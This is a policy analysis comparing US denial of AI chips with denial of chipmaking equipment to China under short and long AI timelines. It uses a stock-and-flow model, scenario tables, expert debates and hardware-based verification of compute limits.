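David Manheim, whose forum post set off the debate with Grunewald, makes the opposite argument about short timelines. He thinks that if powerful AI is very near, the most important task is probably to get countries to cooperate in keeping it under control, and that fights over hardware make this harder. China's reaction to Amodei's September essay gives this argument some support. The essay called for global coordination on AI but also asked Washington not to sell China chips or chipmaking equipment, and Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script, according to Stan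 (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Anthropic replies that China will be readier to discuss safety if the United States is far ahead. A country that is behind may well want the leader to slow down, but it also has good reason to reject any agreement that would keep it in second place, particularly if the leader refuses to let it buy chips. Which motive would prevail depends on Chinese politics, and we cannot infer it from the controls' effect on computing power.

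### If powerful AI is a decade or more away

Patel said, however, that China would win in the long term because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term". The International Center for Law & Economics uses his remark to illustrate a future in which AI takes ten years or more to become transformative and China builds its own chip industry in the meantime.

Patel's prediction goes further than the evidence. In the stock-and-flow model, China recovers from chip denial by year 8, meaning only that it has as many chips as it would have had without the control. To win, China would have to overtake the United States, whose stock is growing quickly, and make enough chips with the tools available to it. Those tools currently limit Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does. The restrictions on chips and on tools therefore work in opposite directions in the long run,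 and Patel does not distinguish between them.

A long timeline also increases one danger of denying China chips. China has less to lose from a war over Taiwan if it cannot buy the chips that TSMC makes there, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out. The longer a ban lasts, the longer this weaker deterrent has to prevent a war. The effect is probably modest for now, since China can still buy the ordinary chips that Taiwan makes in large numbers. It would grow if China could make enough of those chips itself.

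Mark MacCarthy, writing for Brookings in February 2026, argued for looser chip controls on similar grounds. He accepted that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every intellectual task) were close and depended on chips that only the United States could supply. A delay of a few years could then have given American companies a permanent advantage. But he thought AI progress had stalled, so the controls were blocking sales in the world's biggest chip market for little benefit.

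His claim about progress now looks wrong. He wrote that adding more data and computing power seemed "to have hit a wall", with "no dramatic breakthroughs". In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks on its own. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own product, but the AI Futures Project, which has no such product to sell, shortened its timelines twice in 2026.

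MacCarthy could still be right that the United States should loosen chip controls if superintelligence is not near. The less likely an early breakthrough is, the less the United States gains from a temporary chip shortage in China. But it would still gain something, even if no AI ever became superintelligent. MacCarthy expected future progress to come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's tools for programmers and lawyers. These need chips every time someone uses them, so a shortage would leave China with fewer such tools in use.

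He also considers only finished chips. A longer timeline gives equipment controls more time to work, so someone who accepts his reasoning could loosen chip controls and tighten equipment controls. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, has proposed this combination.

### Eight possible worlds

MacCarthy took his question about superintelligence from an article that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. It is available as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a repost of the full text. The article asks whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two possible answers to each question make eight worlds.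 Sullivan and Feldman give explicit advice on export controls in the four where China is racing:

| Course of AI progress | Copying breakthroughs | Advice on export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Tighten them on every layer of the chip supply chain, as far as the government can enforce them |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Depends on why copying is easy |
| Levels off | Hard | Keep them to slow China, without hindering American sales elsewhere |
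| Levels off | Easy | They help less and could even do harm |

The second row bears most on the choice between chips and equipment. If China catches up because it has its own good chips, Sullivan and Feldman consider chip controls "essentially useless". If it catches up through theft or distillation, the controls can still gain time. Equipment controls keep China from making its own good chips in large numbers, so on a longer timeline, denying equipment may be the only way to keep the option of denying chips useful.

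The last two rows show that the date of powerful AI does not settle the choice by itself. Two people could agree that superintelligence is decades away and still disagree about the controls because one thinks Chinese developers can copy American models within months. Distillation makes such copying a practical concern. Anthropic argues that distillation also requires a minimum amount of computing power, so a chip shortage would limit copying too. A shortage would probably limit serving a copied model to many users, but a few chips might be enough to make the copy.

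The framework has no dates and treats every layer of the supply chain alike, so a government in the first of these worlds would still have to decide which layer to tighten first. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that officials who do not know which world they are in should choose the most likely one, prepare for the most dangerous one, and prefer policies they can reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

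### Is 2030 too late?

The dispute between Manheim and his critics is more directly about dates. Manheim argued in his post that if AI takes off before 2028, nobody can build factories in time to change the outcome. If AI develops gradually, he argued, chips will go wherever they earn the most, because smugglers and middlemen will always find a way around a ban. He compared the controls to sanctions on Russian oil, which raise costs without stopping the trade.

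Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, answered that timelines are not simply short or long. He expects China to catch up substantially in chip manufacturing after 2035, but thinks that is much less likely before then. Controls would therefore matter a great deal if powerful AI arrives between 2025 and 2035, and an advantage gained by then might last. A lead of two or three years in computing power could help American companies develop better chip designs, software and cooling systems, which would increase the lead.

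Wildeford also argued that controls are useful even if they leak. Russia still sells its oil under sanctions, but it had to accept $15 to $20 a barrel less than the benchmark price. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, it can run ten times as many AI agents even when both countries have equally good models.

Manheim agreed that timelines form a spectrum, but he doubted that controls would help anywhere on it. He thought that after 2035 Chinese investment would swamp Western production. If powerful AI was two to six years away, he argued, most of the factories that would supply the chips were already planned, and Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent them through intermediaries.

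Grunewald disputed the claims about factories and investment. He noted that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build in Taiwan, so a policy adopted now can change how many chips each country has in five or six years. He also cited an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. Manheim replied that this would change over a decade or more, because Beijing is willing to subsidise an industry for much longer than private investors would fund one.

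Grunewald estimated that chip controls would first affect Chinese models in 2027 and equipment controls around 2030. He thought these dates mattered even to people with short timelines. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for superhuman coders was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Manheim replied that people who expect superhuman coders in 2029 also expect the decisive events to be under way by 2030, so a control that only begins to act then would make no difference in the future they are worried about.

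Manheim's objection to new equipment controls has become stronger since that exchange, because the gap between the forecast and the controls' first effect has widened. Kokotajlo's median forecast has moved earlier, to mid-2028, while the first effect has been pushed back because the MATCH Act had still not become law by December 2026.

Kokotajlo thinks the Automated Coder is as likely to arrive after mid-2028 as before it. In some of the later cases it would arrive well into the 2030s, which would give equipment controls time to take effect. Manheim is right only if powerful AI arrives early and soon settles the competition.

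Wildeford's point about AI agents would apply if, for example, American companies automated AI research in 2028 and China did so in 2030. The Chinese systems would still need chips to do research, write software or control drones, and a shortage of chipmaking tools would limit how many systems China could run. Equipment denial would be irrelevant only if the American lead were already permanent by then or the competition had ended in some other way, such as through an international agreement or a catastrophe.

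Manheim's objection also applies only to new controls. The refusal to sell China EUV machines has been limiting SMIC for several years, so it would affect how many chips China has in 2028. If powerful AI arrives very soon, a new restriction on tools would add little to that effect. Lifting the old one would not help China much either, because China would still have to wait for the machines, install them and learn to use them.

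### Weighting the two policies by date

A government that does not know when powerful AI will arrive can weight each policy's effect in a given year by the chance that powerful AI arrives that year. In the stock-and-flow model, chip denial cuts China's computing power by 59 percent in year 2 and 44 percent in year 5 but leaves it about 1 percent higher in year 8.

Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 60 percent chance of arriving in year 2, 30 percent in year 5 and 10 percent in year 8. The average reduction at the time of arrival under chip denial is

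0.6 × 59 + 0.3 × 44 + 0.1 × (−1) ≈ 48.5 percent

The table compares this with someone who expects a late arrival and gives the same dates odds of 10, 20 and 70 percent.

| Policy | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Average, early arrival likely | Average, late arrival likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip denial | 59% | 44% | About 0% | About 48.5% | About 14% |
| Equipment denial | 0% | 12% | 46% | About 8% | About 34% |

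Chip denial and equipment denial have about the same average if powerful AI has a 25 percent chance of arriving in year 2, 25 percent in year 5, and 50 percent in year 8. Chip denial has the higher average if the chance of year 8 is below about 40 percent, and equipment denial does if that chance is above about 56 percent, however the remaining probability is split between years 2 and 5.

If both policies began in January 2027, year 2 would end in December 2028, year 5 in December 2031 and year 8 in December 2034. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder falls in year 2, when equipment denial has had no effect. The Metaculus date for the first general AI system falls near the end of year 6. Even then, chip denial does more, reducing China's computing power by 32 percent, compared with 22 percent for equipment denial. The survey medians of 2047 and 2050 are much too far in the future for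 the model to be useful.

These results support a weaker form of the usual argument. Short timelines favour denying China chips and long ones favour denying it equipment, but a timeline only counts as long if it is at least seven years, or more than nine if China's chip purchases would otherwise have grown by 30 percent a year.

### What the averages hide

Under chip denial, China would have lost either about half of its computing power or none of it by the time powerful AI arrived. The average of 48.5 percent matches neither outcome, and it would be of little use to a government that feared one far more than the other.

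The averages also treat a given loss of computing power as equally valuable whenever it occurs. If an early arrival would mean a sudden contest for a permanent lead, a shortage in year 2 might matter far more than the same shortage in year 8, when AI might be spreading gradually through the economy. For someone who gives year 2 only a 10 percent chance, chip denial is as valuable as equipment denial if a shortage in that year matters about four and a half times as much as in the other two. Sullivan and Feldman's advice to prepare for the most dangerous world is a reason to give some years more weight than others. But choosing the weights requires a judgement about how bad each future would be, which data on chips cannot provide.

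Losing a large share of computing power can also cause only a short delay. By the method used for DeepSeek's lag, a developer would be set back four to six months by losing 59 percent of its computing power, and three to four months by losing 46 percent. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal in a close race to automate research, but hardly at all if AI takes decades to spread. For economic use, the percentage lost is a better guide than the delay, because a country with half as many chips can run roughly half as many copies of the same model.

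Because training also takes time, a model that appears at the end of year 2 depends mostly on the chips its developer had 6 to 18 months earlier. This lag slightly weakens the case for chip denial, which reduces China's chip stock by 49 percent at the end of year 1, a little less than in year 2. It would weaken the case for equipment denial more, because a model released at the end of year 5 would depend on chips installed around year 4, when equipment denial has reduced the stock by only 4 percent.

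Powerful AI could itself make the model's later figures wrong. Anthropic expects advanced AI to shorten research and development in semiconductors. If American companies automate their research in 2028, their suppliers may improve chips and tools much faster after that. Chinese toolmakers might also speed up, using whatever AI they have. The model's steady growth rates would then be wrong for both countries, and the error would affect the estimate for equipment denial more because nearly all of that policy's effect comes late.

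Finally, the averages assume that a government chooses once. In practice it could start with one control and add the other once it had a better idea of when powerful AI would arrive. The order matters a lot. If the United States and its allies denied China equipment from the start and chips only from year 6, China's stock in year 8 would be about 9.7 million H100-equivalents, 64 percent less than without controls. If they did the reverse, equipment denial would not begin to act until year 9, and China would have lost nothing by year 8.

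Mistakes are also easier to correct with chips than with chipmaking tools. In the model, only about a fifth of the chips China buys in year 1 are still in use by year 8, whereas a lithography machine sold in the same year could still be making chips in the 2040s. A government that expects powerful AI late can therefore delay a ban on chips more safely than a ban on tools. But it would have to recognise the signs of powerful AI at least a year or two in advance, and Chinese companies that saw the same signs would buy as many chips as they could before the ban.

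## Four ways of combining chip and equipment controls

A government can deny China chipmaking tools now and keep a chip ban in reserve, deny both chips and tools at once, deny only chips, or loosen controls on both. Real policies never fit these descriptions exactly, because every government that restricts chips or tools still lets companies sell some of them.

### Selling chips and denying tools

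Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended this combination before the United States had broad controls on AI chips. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, suggested that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly refuse to sell China EUV machines or the best DUV machines. If China also lost advanced etching and deposition tools, he expected its factories to eventually make 90-nanometre chips at best. Leading AI chips needed 16 nanometres or finer, so China would have to keep importing them. In 2021 CSET still called for "maintaining China's advanced chip dependence".

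Flynn (2020) warned in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* that if the United States restricted chips before chipmaking tools, China would invest in its own factories and replace the imports. Flynn wanted to restrict tools first and to block chip sales only to particular users or for particular harmful uses. The United States could then threaten to cut off a buyer that misused its chips.

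His example of what happens otherwise is the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used its own, possibly made with imported tools. Less than 18 months later, the machine was the fastest in the world, and it remained so for two years. But a new processor usually takes more than 18 months to design and manufacture, so China had probably begun work on this one before the controls.

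Governments followed only part of CSET's advice. They blocked EUV machines but let China buy hundreds of DUV machines, so Khan's forecast of 90 nanometres has not been properly tested. His other forecast, that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, has held for seven years. A full ban would now cost ASML about the same share of its revenue as in 2019, when China provided 15 percent by Khan's figures. That share peaked in 2024 and has since fallen back close to its 2019 level.

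Ben Thompson revived the combination in February 2025, mainly to make a war over Taiwan less likely. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he proposed closing the loopholes in the tool controls while letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and Huawei manufacture at TSMC again. China would then depend on Taiwan's factories and have more to lose by attacking. He also feared that a China shut out of AI might attack sooner, before American AI became useful to the military.

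Thompson admits that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI". He also accepts that a stricter tool ban might produce Chinese competitors and leave Western toolmakers with less money for research. He would have the US government subsidise domestic factories for older chips, which would replace some of the toolmakers' lost sales.

The riskiest part of Thompson's plan is letting TSMC make chips for Huawei again. Huawei has more customers than it can supply, and TSMC would remove that limit. Huawei could then win many more developers for its own software, which would work against Thompson's goal of having Nvidia's platform prevail. He is relying on Chinese companies to choose Nvidia once they can buy its best products.

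In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), the think tank ITIF favors selling China only weaker chips such as the H20. It considers chipmaking equipment easier to control than chips, writing that "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Its main concern is revenue, since American companies need large foreign markets to pay for their next generation of chips. But ITIF calls the H20 comparable to the H100, which does 6.7 times as much computation. The H20 would therefore be less useful for training models, and less likely to draw Chinese developers away from Huawei, than that comparison suggests.

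Another approach lets the limit rise as technology improves. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported Trump administration plan to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". At the rate of progress Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, such a chip does about half as much work as the newest one. A buyer could make up the difference with twice as many chips, so a cap on the number of chips would matter more than their age. Under a strict 18-month rule, China could buy Nvidia's B300, which is five times as fast as Huawei's 950DT, from about the middle of 2027.

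Selling chips and denying tools fails if powerful AI arrives early, because China will have bought the chips it needs before the tool controls have much effect. It also achieves little if Beijing refuses to let its companies buy the chips, as it did with most of the H200s. Allies may object, since ASML and Tokyo Electron would have to give up Chinese sales while Nvidia kept selling there. BISI, a British think tank, warns in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea may reconsider their restrictions if American ones seem negotiable under industry pressure.

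### Denying both

In his testimony, McGuire argued for denying China both AI chips and chipmaking equipment. He said the United States can restrict China's supply of AI chips only as long as China cannot make them itself, so the chip controls depend on the equipment controls.

Denying China chipmaking tools gives it a reason to make its own. To hinder that, McGuire would cut off the parts that Chinese toolmakers still buy from Japan and other allied countries, often as replacements for American ones. He would also bar any factory in the world that uses American tools from using Chinese ones, which would deprive Chinese toolmakers of most of their potential customers abroad. China would then have a reason to make the parts as well, so denying it both chips and tools can last only if each earlier stage of production takes China longer to copy.

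In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) defends the chip controls he helped create as President Biden's national security adviser. He writes that relaxing them would mean "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" the United States and its allies have. His argument doesn't depend on when powerful AI will arrive, because he thinks the competition with China has no end date. Much like Feith, he responds to claims that the controls backfired by saying that China was already set on building its own chip industry.

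Sullivan and McGuire disagree about how broad the controls should be. Sullivan favours a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few sensitive technologies. McGuire's broader ban, on every tool for 300-millimetre wafers, would reach most factories making ordinary chips.

Others also want to tighten both layers. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* proposes banning all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wants Congress to watch chip exports more closely and tighten controls on Japanese and Dutch tools.

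How long China would stay short of good chips is uncertain. After the H200 decision, a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said China had no plans to match that chip for two years and might not make a dramatically better one for a decade. Huawei's published plans call for faster progress, but they depend on factories and memory it does not yet have, which is why McGuire puts so much emphasis on chipmaking tools.

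Denying China both chips and chipmaking equipment costs more than any other combination. It would fail if allies refused to join or if Chinese retaliation forced the United States to drop the controls before they achieved their purpose.

### Denying chips while tools still flow

This combination resulted more from compromise than from planning. Someone sure that powerful AI would arrive by 2028 could still defend it, because new tool controls would come too late to matter and continued sales would spare allied toolmakers and the carmakers that need ordinary chips. But if powerful AI came later, China would have used the tools to build the industry that Flynn warned about.

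It only partly describes American and allied practice since 2022. China could buy record numbers of DUV machines, and McGuire reported that allied companies still had staff working inside SMIC and Huawei factories in late 2025. In early 2026, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis, the White House licensed American tools for TSMC's factories in China. But China never received EUV machines, and American toolmakers had to stop supplying advanced Chinese factories.

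The United States did not consistently deny chips either, since the H800 and then the H20 stayed legal for long periods. American policy came closest to this combination between April and July 2025, when the H20 was off limits but many DUV machines were not. In July, the United States allowed the H20 again. At about the same time, it was holding back new tool controls, according to a researcher quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025). For most of the period since 2022, the United States and its allies have partly denied both chips and equipment.

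### Loosening both

Most people who want to sell China more chips still want to deny it chipmaking tools. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, is an exception. His *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026) proposes a sliding scale for controls on both. Controls on processors would cover only the newest designs, such as Nvidia's Rubin or its successor, Feynman. The threshold for advanced manufacturing would move from 14 or 16 nanometres to 3 or 2. He would also lift every control on memory and on the tools for making it.

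Triolo argues that the controls have damaged American toolmakers and turned each restricted Chinese factory into an "incubator" for Chinese tools. He says American companies also know less about what the Chinese industry is doing, because their engineers had to leave. He complains that the government did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rule, and he doubts that the controls have brought any security gains to offset the losses.

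His case is stronger for tools than for AI chips, because Chinese factories buy foreign tools, while Beijing has turned away many of the AI chips that Washington was willing to sell. He cites the steady release of better Chinese models as evidence that the controls failed, but this inference is weak, as it was when critics drew it from DeepSeek's R1.

His line at 3 nanometres would also be difficult to apply. TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses EUV machines, which can also make 3-nanometre chips. If the Netherlands kept these machines out of China, Chinese factories would gain much less than the new line would seem to allow, but letting them in would give up the control that has held SMIC back the most. Ending the memory controls would have a more immediate effect, since memory is probably Huawei's main constraint.

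Loosening both chip and equipment controls makes sense if AI spreads gradually, China would soon replace whatever it cannot buy, and Beijing responds by easing its own restrictions. It fails if a shortage of computing power would have held China back at a time that mattered.

### Do the two layers strengthen each other?

In the stock-and-flow model, China has these amounts of computing power in year 8, in millions of H100-equivalents:

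| | Tools sold | Tools denied |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips sold** | 26.8 | 14.6 |
| **Chips denied** | 27.1 | 7.1 |

Denying tools alone removes 12.2 million and denying chips alone removes none, but denying both removes 19.7 million, far more than the sum of the separate effects.

All of that extra loss comes from substitution. In the model, equipment denial prevents the faster growth in domestic output that a chip ban would otherwise cause. If a chip ban did not speed up domestic production, the effects of the two controls would add up. People who think chip bans push China to make its own chips therefore have the most reason to want equipment controls alongside them.

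The timing also fits, because chip denial covers the years before equipment denial has any effect.

Supporters of chip sales reply that the two policies can also work against each other. They argue that if China can buy Nvidia's chips, it has less need to develop its own chips and the tools to make them. On this view, denying China chips as well would weaken the tool controls.

In the model, home output grows by 10 percent a year from year 4 with tools denied. If a chip ban raised that rate by making Chinese companies work harder on their own tools, the rate would have to reach about 36 percent for China to have as many chips in year 8 as it would have had by importing them. For year 12, about 19 percent would be enough.

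An increase from 10 to 36 percent seems very unlikely. Chinese chipmakers started trying domestic tools mainly because they feared losing foreign ones, and they would still fear that if they could buy Nvidia's processors. Chip sales would reduce their demand for tools only by reducing orders for Chinese AI chips, and for now SMIC's advanced lines are full anyway. An increase to 19 percent is easier to imagine, so the argument for selling chips is stronger on a timeline of 12 years or longer.

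### What a government can take back

A mistaken chip sale does less lasting harm than a mistaken tool sale, because chips drop out of use much sooner than tools.

The table starts from a policy of denying China both chips and chipmaking equipment, and shows what China would gain from two kinds of two-year lapse. It assumes that the chip sales do not change how fast China's own chip output grows.

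| Lapse | Extra computing power in year 5 | Extra computing power in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on sale in years 1 and 2 | 39% | 13% |
| Tool controls begin two years late | 47% | 89% |

The effect of the chip sales fades as the chips drop out of use, but the effect of the late tool controls keeps growing and would eventually leave China with more than twice the computing power it would otherwise have had.

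After a tool is sold, the seller's government can still ban servicing it. A chip needs much less help from its maker once it is running.

Bans also have effects that outlast them. If a chip ban without tool controls lasted five years in the model, China's domestic output would be 29 percent larger than without the ban, and would stay that much larger even if imports resumed and growth returned to its earlier rate. The factories would remain, as would the engineers who had learned to write software for Huawei's chips. For the same reason, the International Center for Law & Economics doubts that the United States could restore China's dependence on Taiwan once Chinese companies could make the best chips themselves.

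This weakens Thompson's proposal more than CSET's, because Thompson wants to restore a dependence after years of controls, while Khan and Flynn wanted to preserve one that still existed.

### Bargaining with Beijing

Chip sales are easy to bargain with because a government can allow or forbid them within weeks. Washington lifted its 2025 restriction on the H20 after three months as part of a trade arrangement. Fortune reported that by August Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their Chinese sales in return for licences.

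But a permission that Washington can withdraw so quickly is worth less to a company planning a data centre. Beijing would probably value tools more, because it could keep using them if relations worsened. That also makes tools a worse concession for Washington, which could not easily get them back if Beijing broke the deal. Any deal on tools would also need Dutch and Japanese consent, and Chatham House argues that allies in the chip supply chain already find American policy too erratic to plan around.

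Beijing also has a fast-acting threat. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which go into cars and missiles. It widened the controls in October and then suspended the expansion. Triolo blames American technology controls for Beijing's restrictions and thinks the restrictions will constrain American policy for a decade. But the April measure came just after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the technology controls were surely not the only cause.

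Manufacturers constantly use up magnets, so a cutoff can stop production within months, while most new tool controls take years to have a serious effect. Exchanging these threats therefore favours Beijing. The researcher quoted by Export Compliance Daily said that American officials hesitated to add tool controls in mid-2025 partly because they feared retaliation over rare earths.

The US government's fastest threat is to stop selling chips to China, which it can threaten only while it is selling them. In bargaining terms, this is probably the best argument for selling chips while denying chipmaking equipment. The argument is weak for now because the Chinese government has kept its companies from relying on American chips.

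### Verifying a limit on AI computing

The United States and China might one day agree to limit how much computing power anyone uses to train AI. Each would want to check that the other was complying, and the ways they could check would depend partly on who makes China's chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or limit AI. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts its operations. No working prototype exists. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to put it into wide use. If they began in January 2027, such meters would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that the concentration of chipmaking in a few companies, which makes the idea practical, may not last much beyond then.

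Only cooperating manufacturers would install the meters. The next table shows China's computing power in year 8 of the model, in millions of H100-equivalents, split between imported chips that could have meters and all other chips. It counts every chip imported since year 1 as having a meter, which is a generous assumption.

| Policy | Could have meters | No meters |
|---|---|---|
| Sell both | 8.3 | 18.5 |
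| Deny chips only | 0 | 27.1 |
| Deny tools only | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Deny both | 0 | 7.1 |

Denying tools does the most to limit China's unmetered computing power. If a government denies tools, selling metered chips increases China's total computing power without increasing the part that is hard to monitor. Someone who hopes for an agreement in the 2030s therefore has a reason to prefer selling chips and denying tools to denying both.

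China might refuse to buy such chips, though. It has already rejected the H20 on security grounds, and a chip with an American-designed meter would worry it more. Chinese negotiators would also want to inspect American data centres and the Taiwanese factories that supply them.

Verification would still be possible if China had a separate chip supply chain. Advanced chip factories are large and few, and inspectors could count the wafers passing through them if China let them in. Governments could also monitor how much electricity data centres use, whoever made the chips. Ansari considers this monitoring possible today but too crude to tell AI training from other heavy computing. No published study has measured how often it would raise a false alarm. If China made all its own chips, an agreement would therefore depend much more on what China allowed inspectors to see.
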